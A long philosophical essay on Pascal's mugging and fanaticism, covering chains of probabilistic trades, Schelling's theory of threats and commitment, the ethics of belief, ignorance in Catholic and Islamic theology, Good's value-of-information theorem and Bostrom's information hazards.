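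He opens with a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. The money could save one life for certain by preventing malaria, or it could fund research with a minute chance of eventually bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. His first argument replaces that single leap with many small steps. For example, a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a million seems better still. If each trade multiplies the lives by 1,000 and the probability by 0.99, then 22,911 trades reduce the probability to less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If every trade is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

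Beckstead and Thomas tell a similar story in which the devil offers a dying person a series of trades, each multiplying their happy years by ten but cutting the probability of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades the chance of any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. The argument also works for suffering, which makes it closer to a threat. The person starts with a probability of 0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of suffering for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and each trade cuts the suffering to a tenth but makes it about 0.1% more probable. Every trade looks sensible, but together they replace a vast harm that would almost certainly never have happened with a year of suffering for certain.

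This leaves three options. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it approves of the whole chain, and *timid* if at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for slightly worse odds. The third option is to deny that "better than" carries over from step to step. They spend little time on that option and do not choose between the other two.

Timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. A raffle ticket might have a 10% chance of winning and save 1,000 lives if it wins. A second ticket has the same chance of winning, but a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The second ticket is surely better. A third changes those figures to 100,000 and 998, and each later ticket again multiplies the larger figure by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 replacements, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and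 otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to call this ticket no better than the original, although each replacement risked only one life for a tenfold gain that was almost certain if the ticket won.

### Can one refuse the trades?

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about fine differences between small probabilities, but it does not show that small probabilities deserve unlimited weight. The intuition that each trade is an improvement concerns equally unfamiliar numbers, so it may be unreliable too.

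His later arguments, like one of Beckstead and Thomas's, appeal to remote events. Whether to take a gamble today should not depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt or live in another galaxy. The natural principle behind this is *separability*: if one gamble is better than another, adding the same distant lives to both does not change which is better. Theories that reject fanaticism tend to violate this principle, making today's choice depend on those distant lives.

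*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the principle cannot hold without restriction if the number of happy lives is all that matters. In its example, a fair coin is tossed until it lands on heads. Gamble W creates 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Gambles X and Y depend on these tosses and on one extra coin.

| Gamble | Extra coin heads, one toss | Extra coin heads, two tosses | Extra coin tails, one toss | Extra coin tails, two tosses |
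|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Two copies of W | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

X has a one-half chance of 1 life, a one-quarter chance of 3, a one-eighth chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8, and so on, so it is better than X, and likewise better than Y. By separability, one W here and another in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But both combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land. Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle can still support fanaticism, but leaves the question open. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises his argument needs can survive the objection.

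Fanaticism about finite losses also extends to infinite ones. Suppose that, for any certain finite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some larger finite loss is worse. Then a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss is at least as bad as that, and so worse than any certain finite loss. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding attitude to infinite rewards *infinity obsession*. Someone who consistently gives in to finite threats, on the grounds that any probability matters if the harm is large enough, should accept any finite sacrifice to remove any remaining chance of hell, however small.

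Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares ordinary decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for medium-sized objects at moderate speeds and fails at the extremes. Expected value might likewise be a good guide to decisions about insurance and medicine but a bad one when probabilities are as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The comparison is attractive, but physicists can say where classical mechanics fails and what replaces it, while the chains of trades make it difficult to say either for expected value.

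Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that small probabilities are not really the issue. In one choice, a person can take a certain gain of 1 unit or a 0.2% chance of 1,000. In another, the 1,000 units already have a 49.9% chance of arriving, and the person can either raise that to 50.1% or add 1 unit to every outcome. Anyone who finds the first gamble reckless should find the second reckless too, even though none of its probabilities is small enough to ignore. Voting is like the second gamble, since one vote slightly changes a substantial chance that a candidate will win. So is religious practice for someone who already thinks damnation is a serious possibility and hopes to make it slightly less likely.

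Tarsney proves that nobody can always refuse such exchanges while avoiding circular preferences, respecting a minimal dominance principle and allowing that any outcome could be better or worse. He concludes that those who dislike fanaticism should not claim that reason requires its opposite. They can have incomplete preferences, ranking neither the sure thing nor the long shot above the other. A victim with such preferences may keep the wallet without having to find a probability below which threats can be ignored.

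## Is it wise to refuse threats as a policy?

A mugger gains nothing by threatening someone who never gives in, so muggers who know that a person always refuses have no reason to approach them, however large a harm they could threaten. A policy of refusal therefore seems to protect the victim without requiring any estimate of how likely a threat is to be real. But it works only against harm that somebody would inflict to get something, and some harm has other causes.

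### Threats and warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a declaration that, if the other party does not comply, one will do something one would by then prefer not to do. He suggests calling it a "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, since he would be glad to have the man removed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would presumably rather not.

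A warning can still be conditional, as when a trespasser is told that the police will come if he stays. It differs from a threat because the harm does not depend on anyone's hope of changing his mind. One test is whether the harm would still follow if the speaker had known from the start that nobody would listen. Smoking would cause lung cancer even if doctors knew that smokers would ignore them, but a blackmailer who knew that the victim would never pay would have no reason to make the threat.

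Which replies are worth making depends on whether one faces a threat or a warning. Doubts about infinite utilities, tiny credences and opposite hypotheses apply to both, because they concern how likely the harm is and how much weight it deserves. A reputation for stubbornness helps only against threats, since ignoring all doctors on principle does not make a smoker any less likely to fall ill.

### The refusal game

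Suppose a threatener demands 10 units from a victim. The threatener loses 1 unit by making the demand and another 4 by punishing a refusal. The victim loses 100 if punished.

| What happens | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | 9 | −10 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, no punishment | −1 | 0 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, punishment | −5 | −100 |

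Once the victim has refused, punishment cannot bring in money, so the threatener does better to walk away and lose 1 than to punish and lose 5. A victim who sees this will refuse, and a threatener who expects refusal will not make the threat. Schelling points out that the threatener has an incentive to make a binding commitment to carry out the threat, even though there is never an incentive to carry it out.

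Such a commitment removes the third row, so the victim must lose either 10 or 100, and someone who decides each case on its merits will pay. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop has reduced his freedom of action, so the other driver has to yield. Union negotiators who would lose their jobs if they settled for less have changed their payoffs.

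Now suppose that the victim refuses every demand, whatever the punishment, and that the threatener knows this. Even a threatener who can make a binding commitment would get −5 from making a threat and 0 from not making one, and so makes no threat. Because the victim is willing to accept the worst outcome in the table, that outcome doesn't happen, and the victim ends up with 0 rather than the −10 that someone who decides each case on its merits would get.

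A threatener can be deterred without being certain that the victim will refuse. If the threatener's credence in refusal is *r*, a binding threat has an expected gain of 9(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 9 − 14*r*, which is negative once *r* is above 9/14, or about 64%. Threats are easier to deter when the threatener would lose more by punishing. If the threatener would lose 400 units by punishing instead of 4, a 3% chance of refusal would be enough.

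A threat can frighten a victim even if carrying it out would also hurt the threatener, as long as the victim believes the threatener is committed to it. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener. For example, a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the owner of the old car believes it.

Schelling mentions other defences for victims, such as doing the forbidden act before anyone can threaten, sharing the risk with others, being too obstinate to heed a threat, and being out of reach of messages. He counts dogs, small children, fanatics and martyrs as immune. But the threatener has to see the obstinacy before committing to the threat. Being "incredulous, or out of town, when the messenger arrives" does no good, he writes, if the threat is already binding.

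### When refusal fails

Refusal fails if the threatener cannot find out the victim's policy. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a society where a certain oath makes an offer final. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them with incompatible offers and no sale. A victim whose policy is secret runs the same risk, and may lose the full 100 units by keeping to it.

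A threatener may also have made the commitment before the victim adopted any policy. On Schelling's analysis, the commitment changes the threatener's real incentives, so the message that follows is in effect a warning. Refusing now costs the victim 90 units more than paying, and the only reason left to refuse is the effect on other threateners who may be watching. If the victim makes an exception for binding threats, threateners will learn to commit themselves early. Without the exception, the victim has to follow the policy on the one day when it does nothing but harm. (The problem becomes stranger still if the threatener lives later than the victim.)

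Finally, some threateners gain from punishing. Schelling notes that one way to make a threat credible is to give sadists the power to punish. Suppose the threatener gains 3 units of pleasure from punishing instead of losing 4. A refused threat is then worth −1 + 3 = 2 to the threatener, who will make it even to someone certain to refuse.

Punishing a refusal can also benefit a threatener by protecting their reputation. Schelling quotes a history of India on the bards who escorted treasure through Gujarat. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself or his own child. The bards carried out such threats because the standing of their caste depended on it. A threatener who deals with many victims may likewise punish one who refuses, to deter the others from refusing.

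Refusing is better than paying only if these failures are rare enough. Suppose that 100 people would threaten anyone who pays, and each would take 10 units. Someone who pays loses 1,000 units in all. Someone who refuses loses 100 units to each person who makes the threat anyway and carries it out, so refusing is better if fewer than ten people do this. In general, their share must be below *c*/*H*, the ratio of cost to harm that also set the limit for opposite hypotheses. This ratio shrinks toward zero as the harm grows.

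This calculation somewhat understates the case for refusal, because it assumes that giving in makes a person safe. Someone who always gives in will attract more than 100 threateners, and two of them may make incompatible demands. Even so, a policy that works very well against ordinary blackmail may not justify refusing an enormous threat.

### Muggers, preachers and hell

Yudkowsky's mugger wants five dollars, and he would gain nothing by killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people after a refusal. His demand is therefore a threat, and he has done nothing to make it credible. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, says that some threats are inherently persuasive, some have to be made persuasive, and some are "bound to look like bluffs". Nobody doubted Churchill when he said that the British would fight on the beaches, but the mugger has no such obvious motive to keep his word, and he offers no contract or reputation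 in its place. Naming a larger number may weaken the threat. Schelling says that in general no threat is too large to deter, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, but he makes an exception for threats too large for the victim to believe.

Carrier describes a religious mugging, the *Liar's Wager*, in which someone demands all of a person's wealth within 24 hours and threatens to cast a spell that will otherwise trap the person's soul in hell forever. Carrier uses the example to argue that credence should fall as the claimed stakes rise. Giving in would also leave the victim penniless by the next day and give other liars a reason to try the same thing on somebody else.

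The argument from incentives, however, applies mainly to liars, who could not have carried out the threat anyway. If the mugger really can create and kill people in such numbers, it is hard to see why he wants five dollars, and nobody knows whether a policy of refusal would deter him. The policy protects people from losing money to liars, which is a good reason to adopt it, but it does little about the unlikely case that the threat is real, which is what made the expected harm so large. Someone who multiplies credence by harm without limit will still pay. The policy is more useful to people who have already decided, on other grounds, that so small a credence should not settle the matter.

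Pascal's God is a different case. Carrier calls the Wager a veiled threat and compares it to telling people that hospitals will turn them away unless they swear allegiance to Kim Jong-un. The comparison fits a god who damns people to obtain their worship. But Christians usually describe damnation as just punishment, or as something sinners choose for themselves. Neither account makes damnation depend on whether the prospect of hell changes anyone's conduct, so telling people about hell is more like the landowner's warning about the police.

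Refusal would not help even if God announces hell in order to make people believe, which would make it a threat. Brecka argues in *Pascal’s Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory* that a person in hell can gain nothing from a punishment that never ends. Once that person's last chance to repent has passed, the punishment cannot change their conduct either. A God who inflicts it anyway is keeping a commitment or has some other reason to punish, and refusal would not prevent the punishment in either case.

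Kevin Grumball (2013), in the thesis *Pascal's Wager*, makes a similar point about boycotts. People boycott a country that practises apartheid to change its behaviour, but there is no sign that refusing the Wager would change God's. A preacher who raises money by describing hell might choose another subject if nobody gave, but the preacher does not control what happens after death. Refusing threats as a policy therefore does not change how probable the doctrine of hell is.

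### Clifford's shipowner and Quinn's reply

Even if complying is prudent, it may be wrong. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, trusts in Providence, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown when it sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for their deaths and concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence.

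The philosopher Philip Quinn accepts this principle for the sake of argument but asks how much evidence is sufficient. He suggests the answer depends on what is at stake, and Clifford's example supports him. The owner could have had the ship inspected at little cost, and many people died when it sank. As Grumball remarks, nobody would blame the owner for failing to check whether the ship needed repainting.

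The philosopher George Mavrodes gives the example of a meatloaf that has been in the fridge for an unknown time. It may be fine, but food poisoning does much more harm than a free meal does good. He argues that when the evidence is balanced, this difference justifies choosing one side over the other.

Joshua Golding (1996), in a review of *Gambling on God*, replies that Clifford would let the stakes affect what people do but not what they believe. This seems right about the meatloaf, since a sensible person throws it away without becoming any surer that it is bad. Quinn's reply therefore supports living as though God exists (an acceptance wager) better than it supports believing that God exists. Golding thinks Pascal could answer that the choice between theism and atheism is forced, so everyone has to believe something on insufficient evidence. But Pascal shows at most that people have to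 choose how to live, and they can go to mass or stay at home without making up their minds about God.

Clifford's rule about belief does not directly apply to a mugging, because the victim can pay without believing the threat. His worry about the social effects of credulity is more relevant. People who pay on slight evidence make false threats profitable, and other people then have to deal with those threats. The victim's decision table leaves out this harm to others.

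### Complicity in an unjust scheme

In 1971 the philosopher Terence Penelhum raised a different moral objection, that it is immoral to deprive people of eternal life for any offence, especially unbelief. He thinks that honest doubt is possible, which answers the defence that unbelievers deserve blame for deceiving themselves. If he is right, anyone who follows the Wager must come to approve of an immoral policy, and so becomes complicit in it. He holds that prudence should not override this objection.

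Quinn replies that no human can earn infinite happiness, so God wrongs nobody by giving it to some people and not to others. Golding thinks this answers the objection. Grumball is less persuaded, and imagines someone who could send an immense pile of food to a disaster area but chooses not to.

Quinn's reply concerns only a gift that God withholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that God treats unbelievers justly, and Pascal leaves open whether he does. If unbelievers suffer endless torment, a defender has to show that they deserve it, which does not follow from the claim that nobody deserves heaven. Quinn can therefore answer Penelhum only on the version of the Wager that includes a promise and no threat.

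Grumball also argues that the morality of an act does not depend on who commands it. If Satan ordered people to love their neighbours, loving them would still be good. He adds that accepting salvation is not wrong even if God distributes it unfairly, since turning it down would not obviously save anyone else.

This is convincing for commands to do something good or harmless, but worship is harder to separate from the character of the one being worshipped. Brecka borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis about Fritz, a neo-Nazi who adores Hitler but never attacks anyone, because he thinks only Hitler is worthy to commit such acts. Lewis judges Fritz evil for admiring an evil man while knowing what made him evil. Brecka thinks worshipping a God who damns unbelievers is wrong for the same reason, since anyone who has considered the Wager knows that the God it describes damns them.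 John Stuart Mill refused to call a being good unless it was good in the ordinary human sense, and wrote that if such a being could send him to hell for this, "to hell I will go".

### Does an infinite penalty excuse compliance?

Few people would require everyone to show Mill's courage. Brecka tells a story about a ruler called the Royal, who treats loyal subjects with great kindness but is said to torture or execute anyone who will not swear fealty. A farmer learns that his village will soon be under the Royal's control. Brecka thinks that it would be wrong for the farmer to swear, but that we could excuse him for doing so to save himself. Refusing would be *supererogatory*, meaning good but more than duty requires. Brecka draws the same conclusion about refusing to wager for God.

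He extends this even to people who think hell is probably just. He compares someone who refuses the Wager to a worker who refuses to demolish a derelict house because there is a very small chance that teenagers are living in it, even though the worker may lose their job. But unlike the worker's refusal, which might save the teenagers, refusing the Wager would save nobody. If refusing it is admirable, that can only be because the person declines to take part in something that may be evil.

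Instead of worship or loyalty, a threatener might demand that someone torture a child. If larger penalties always excused worse acts, an infinite penalty would excuse this one, and multiplying credence by harm would still excuse it at a credence of one in a billion. Graham Oppy describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets and an infinite prize, ω, in which a person who already holds 900 tickets could get one more by betraying all their friends and family. The extra ticket is worth ω/1,000, which is more than any finite loss, but hardly anyone would think this made the betrayal acceptable. Brecka takes the case to suggest that decision theory and morality can conflict.

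People excuse a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint because few of them could resist such fear, not because of this kind of multiplication. Someone who really expects to burn forever may be even more frightened, and deserves at least as much sympathy. Someone who thinks hell has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and complies because of a calculation, is not under that pressure and cannot use it as an excuse. Even for the terrified, an excuse reduces the blame without making the act right. It also weakens as the harm to others grows, so most people would forgive the clerk for handing over the bank's money but not for shooting the customers.

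## When is it safer not to know?

In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), the American writer Annie Dillard retells a conversation she had read about between a hunter and a missionary priest who had taught him about hell. The hunter asked, "If I did not know about God and sin, would I go to hell?" The priest said no, not if he did not know. "Then why," asked the hunter, "did you tell me?" (quoted in Townsend 2007, in *Grace in the Arts*).

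If the priest is right, the hunter was in no danger until the priest arrived. Now he must believe and repent to escape hell. A policy of refusing threats would not help him, but living somewhere the priest never went would have kept him safe.

The hunter's complaint is a reverse wager. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The threat, if it is real, falls only on people who have heard of it.
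2. Anyone who hears of it must either pay the cost of complying or risk an enormous harm.
3. Anyone who does not hear of it carries on as before.
4. Whatever else one would learn by inquiring is worth less than complying costs.

The conclusion is that people should avoid finding out about the threat and avoid telling anyone else.

Townsend, writing in an evangelical journal, doubts the first premise. He thinks the priest's answer is questionable because Paul argues in his letter to the Romans that God's power is plain from the created world and that even pagans "are without excuse". Other Christians, and many Muslims, accept that ignorance can excuse a person, but they attach conditions that matter to anyone who hopes to rely on it.

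### Blameless and culpable ignorance

Catholic theologians call ignorance *invincible* if a person could not have overcome it with reasonable effort, and *vincible* if they could have. According to the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, a person is not to blame for evil done in invincible ignorance, although it remains an evil. But someone who "takes little trouble to find out what is true and good" is to blame.

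In Catholic Answers' *Ignorance* (2020), Joseph Delany says the effort a person makes to dispel their ignorance should match the importance of the matter and the person's abilities. They need not make every possible effort, or people would have to consult the pope about everything. Delany calls ignorance *crass* if a person makes practically no effort to dispel it, and *affected* if they deliberately cultivate it to avoid giving something up.

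Following the reverse wager means choosing affected ignorance. Delany describes a man who does this, refusing to learn the Church's doctrines for fear that he would then have to embrace them. He thinks this man is "in a bad plight" and guilty, though less so than one who stays ignorant out of scorn. Delany reports that theologians disagree about whether affected ignorance makes people more or less guilty. Heschmeyer (2024), in *Invincible Ignorance Is Not a Ticket to Heaven*, takes the stricter view that wilful ignorance of the gospel makes the sin worse.

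Under this standard, the effort a person must put into inquiry grows with the threatened harm. Someone who suspects that they may face eternal suffering has as strong a reason to inquire as anyone could have. Deliberate ignorance is therefore least excusable for threats of eternal suffering, although these threats also make it most tempting.

The answer also depends on what the person does not know. The hunter asked about not knowing of God and sin, which is different from not knowing about hell. Delany holds that people who know an act is wrong still incur its penalty even if they have never heard of it, except when the penalty is a Church censure. A murderer who knows that murder is wrong therefore gains nothing by avoiding sermons on hell. Nor could he claim not to know that murder is wrong, since Delany thinks nobody can be invincibly ignorant of the first principles of morality.

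The Second Vatican Council added a condition in the 1960s. *The Truth About Invincible Ignorance* (Heschmeyer, 2026) quotes the council's statement about people who do not know the gospel "through no fault of their own" but who seek God sincerely and try to do his will. Someone who avoids the subject to stay safe is at fault for not knowing and is not sincerely seeking God.

Al-Ghazali, who also gave an early version of Pascal's argument, divided non-Muslims into three classes in his *Faysal al-Tafriqa*. In the translation that *Three Camps of Disbelief* (2013) reproduces, one class has never heard of Muhammad. Another lives beside Muslims, mixes with them and denies the revelation. The third has heard Muhammad's name, but only in stories about "a lying imposter". Al-Ghazali excuses these people along with those who have heard nothing, because they have never learned what Muhammad was really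 like.

He applied this generously. In *Document 8*, another translation, he expects God's mercy to cover most of the Turks and Byzantine Christians of his time, those in distant regions that the call to Islam had not reached. SeekersGuidance's *Is Imam al-Ghazali's View on the Excused Ignorant Valid?* defends his position with a Quranic verse in which God promises not to punish people before sending them a messenger.

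Al-Ghazali also excuses people who die while sincerely investigating the true message, but not those too arrogant or negligent to look into it. Someone who has already heard the message is therefore safer investigating it than avoiding it. Al-Ghazali's treatment of people who had heard only slanders raises another difficulty for the reverse wager, because it is unclear how much a person has to know before they count as having heard of a threat.

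### Good's theorem

Decision theory provides a more general case for inquiry. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a racehorse called Eclipse. A bettor may know only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, or may know much more. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each body of evidence gives its own correct probability. Good answered that the bettor can expect to choose better with it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

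The proof is short. Let *E* stand for a possible result of looking, P(*E*) for the person's credence in that result, and U(*A*, *E*) for the expected utility of act *A* if the result is *E*. Someone who chooses now has to choose one act for every possible result. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for the result they find. The two options are worth:

Choose now: the maximum, over all acts *A*, of Σ P(*E*) × U(*A*, *E*)

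Look first: Σ P(*E*) × the maximum, over all acts *A*, of U(*A*, *E*)

For each result, the best act is at least as good as the act the person would have chosen without knowing the result. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second total is at least as large as the first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with taxation. A government that can set the best tax regime for each state will raise at least as much total income as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country.

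They also use the example of a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum, that wins or loses $1. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the bettor thinks Red Rum has an 80% chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 40% chance otherwise. Without the tip, the bettor gives Red Rum a 60% chance, so the bet has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With the tip, the bettor bets only after a favourable forecast, which gives an expected utility of (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.3, so listening is worth ten cents.

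The theorem assumes that the person will respond rationally to what they learn. It also assumes that U(*A*, *E*) is the same in both sums, so that an act is worth as much to someone who has learned that *E* is true as to someone who has not. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an everyday case in which the second assumption fails. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could first read a summary of the novel that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 units unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. A reader who skips the summary will choose the novel and get 10 units, while one who reads it will choose the biography and get only 6.

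The reverse wager violates the same assumption. If the threatening power exists, a person who has never heard of it loses nothing by carrying on as usual, but a person who has heard of it may lose a billion units. The terms in the two sums no longer match, so the proof does not apply. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional response, that apparent exceptions to Good's principle contain a hidden penalty for learning. On that view the theorem is true but does not cover these cases. On either view, the person has to compare the value of the information with the harm from exposure to it.

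Ahmed and Salow describe another way the theorem can fail, in which the evidence itself misleads. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance shows its position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the viewer now thinks the number is probably even, when it is odd. Suppose a bet on even and a bet on odd each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. A sensible person would buy neither before looking, but would always buy the losing one afterwards.

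Philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. Still, if someone knew that a book would mislead them as reliably as this clock does, they would have a good reason not to open it. But they would need grounds for expecting it to mislead them. Expecting it to change their mind is not enough, because good evidence does that too.

### Threats that do not arrive

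Schelling includes people whom messages cannot reach among those immune to threats, since a threatener gains nothing from a message that will not arrive. Bostrom (2011) makes the same point about blackmail in *Information Hazards*, where he notes that it cannot happen while the target does not know what the blackmailer has.

Bostrom calls this a *commitment hazard*, a risk that information will make a person less able to commit credibly to a course of action. His other example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot judge when to swerve, so the other driver has to give way. The blindfold helps only if the other driver sees it in time. Ignorance does not deter a threatener who wrongly assumes that the message has arrived, just as a secret policy of refusal does not deter one who is unaware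 of it.

Knowledge can also be dangerous when nobody is making a threat. Bostrom uses the term *knowing-too-much hazard* for cases where having certain information makes a person a target. After Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials said she had died of appendicitis. The people who had found her body were in grave danger because they knew this was false. Bostrom also mentions the Khmer Rouge, who set out to exterminate Cambodia's entire intellectual class.

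The hunter's knowledge makes him liable to punishment, as in Stalin's Russia, and he can escape by doing what someone wants, as in blackmail.

Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from true information. An empty threat can still create one, because it is true that somebody made the threat, and learning this can do harm. Bostrom imagines Bob, who does whatever a certain scripture commands but does not know that it commands people to drink sea water. Telling Bob about this command gives him accurate information and may kill him. Similarly, someone who learns that a book contains a threat may give up a great deal to satisfy a power that does not exist.

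### What it costs to look

Suppose a book describes a power that punishes only people who have read about it. A person who has not read the book thinks there is a 1 in a million chance that the power exists. If it does, it would do a billion units of harm to a reader who defied it. Complying would do the reader 50 units of harm, and reading the book would otherwise bring 20 units of benefit.

| | The threat is real (1 in a million) | The threat is empty | Expected utility |
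|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then ignore the threat | −999,999,980 | 20 | −980 |
| Look, then comply | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Do not look | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has read the book should comply, because ignoring the threat is worse by 950 units. Leaving the book closed is better than complying by 30 units, almost entirely because it avoids having to obey a power that is almost certainly imaginary.

The result depends on the numbers. If the credence were below 2 in 100 million, the expected harm would be less than the 20 units the book is worth, so the person should read it and ignore the threat. If the book were worth more than 50 units, the person should read it and comply, however terrible the threat, because a reader who can comply never has to lose more than the cost of complying.

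Not looking has no such limit if there is any chance that ignorance is dangerous. Suppose the person also considers a power that punishes only wilful ignorance, with the same billion units of harm. Looking and complying is still worth −30, but the value of not looking now depends on how likely the person thinks it is that this second power exists.

| Credence in a power that punishes only wilful ignorance | Expected utility of not looking | Better choice |
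|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Do not look |
| 1 in 100 million | −10 | Do not look |
| 3 in 100 million | −30 | Equal |
| 10 in 100 million | −100 | Look, then comply |
| 100 in 100 million | −1,000 | Look, then comply |

Looking is better above 3 in 100 million, which is only 3% of the person's credence in the original threat. In general, the threshold is 30 divided by the harm. If both powers threatened a trillion units, it would fall to 3 in 100 billion, so relying on ignorance becomes riskier as the threatened harm grows.

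An opponent could add a power that punishes curiosity even in obedient readers, which would raise the threshold by the credence it received. The choice then depends on which power is more probable, as with other opposite hypotheses. The power that punishes wilful ignorance has some support that a newly invented god lacks. Theologians condemned affected ignorance long before anyone could have used the idea in this argument. A threatener who wants obedience also has a motive to punish people who avoid hearing the threat, because otherwise everyone would avoid it. Even a single power could be enough to decide the question. If more than 3 in 100 of the powers that might punish defiance would also punish deliberate avoidance, the person should look.

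### The person who has already heard

Anyone who can fill in the table already knows that there may be a power that punishes defiance, and has some idea of what it would take to satisfy it. If that is enough to expose them, then, like the hunter, they have lost the safety of ignorance and can no longer get the zero in the bottom row. Whatever they read next, they must either comply, at a loss of 50, or ignore the threat, at an expected loss of 1,000.

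Someone who has not heard of any such threat could still adopt a general rule of avoiding subjects that might contain one. With the numbers above, exploring a subject gains 20 units, from which we subtract 50 if a threat turns up. Exploring is better unless the chance of meeting a threat is above 40%. Hardly any subject is that dangerous, so a person following the rule would miss a great deal of useful knowledge for very little protection.

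Good's theorem applies again to someone who is already exposed. Further reading can't expose them again, so it no longer changes the payoffs, and it might show that the threat is empty. Suppose an investigation involves no loss in itself and has a 50% chance of refuting the threat completely. Complying at once means losing 50 units, while investigating first and complying only if the threat survives has an expected loss of 25. So even on the premises that seemed to favour ignorance, nearly everyone in a position to consider them does better to investigate.

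A defender could reply that a rumour does not count as hearing, and that the danger begins with the details. Al-Ghazali's view of people who had heard only slanders gives this some precedent. The closed book would then still protect the person, but the table would be incomplete, because it assumes that reading could never show the threat to be empty. If there is a chance *s* that the book will refute it completely, looking is worth

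20 − 50(1 − *s*)

which is above zero when *s* is more than 60%. A partial refutation is less useful. If the reader would be left with a credence of 1 in 100 million, ignoring the threat would still have an expected cost of 10, and the chance of such a refutation would have to exceed 75%. Many threats are flimsy enough to meet that standard. It is also hard to see why a power that wanted obedience would spare people who knew just enough to avoid learning its demands.

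The reverse wager would also protect any false doctrine from criticism. Anyone can add to a doctrine the claim that people who examine it and remain unconvinced will suffer for it. If this threat were reason enough not to examine a doctrine, the followers of two contradictory doctrines that both included it could never safely compare them. At least one group would be wrong, and its members would have given up their means of finding out.

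Such a clause is some evidence against the doctrine that contains it, since close examination usually damages false claims more than true ones. Suppose that half of all false doctrines carry the clause and only a tenth of true ones do. Finding it would then divide the odds that the doctrine is true by five. This would reduce a credence of 1 in a million to about 1 in 5 million, which is still four times the level at which the reader in the example should ignore the threat. Suspicion of the clause is therefore a good reason to investigate the doctrine, but not enough to dismiss it without investigating.

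Ignorance protects some people. The target of a blackmail attempt is safe from the demand until it arrives, and people who knew nothing about Alliluyeva's death were safer than those who found her body. In both cases, nobody was going to punish them for not knowing, and knowing would not have helped them avoid another danger. A trespasser is worse off for not having read the sign, because the police will come anyway and reading it would have given him a chance to leave.

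People protected by ignorance can seldom choose it for the reasons that make it valuable, since they would have to know those reasons first. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with *Conditionality*, the principle that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. In their example, a bettor does this without necessarily learning the answer, by programming a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of. A friend who had already read the dangerous book could help in a similar way, by passing on the useful parts and leaving out the threat. The other person would gain the 20 units without the exposure, but the friend would have to decide what that person may know.

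### Should the priest have told him?

In *The transparent missionary*, a satire by Charlie Kraybill in Geez, a missionary openly warns 108 Buddhist monks that their ignorance currently keeps them in a state of grace, that his sermon will make them accountable, and that they may wish to leave. None of them leaves or converts, so all 108 lose their places in the Book of Life. The missionary admits that he has no good reason for putting them at risk, but says that his mission board and Christ's command to preach oblige him to go on.

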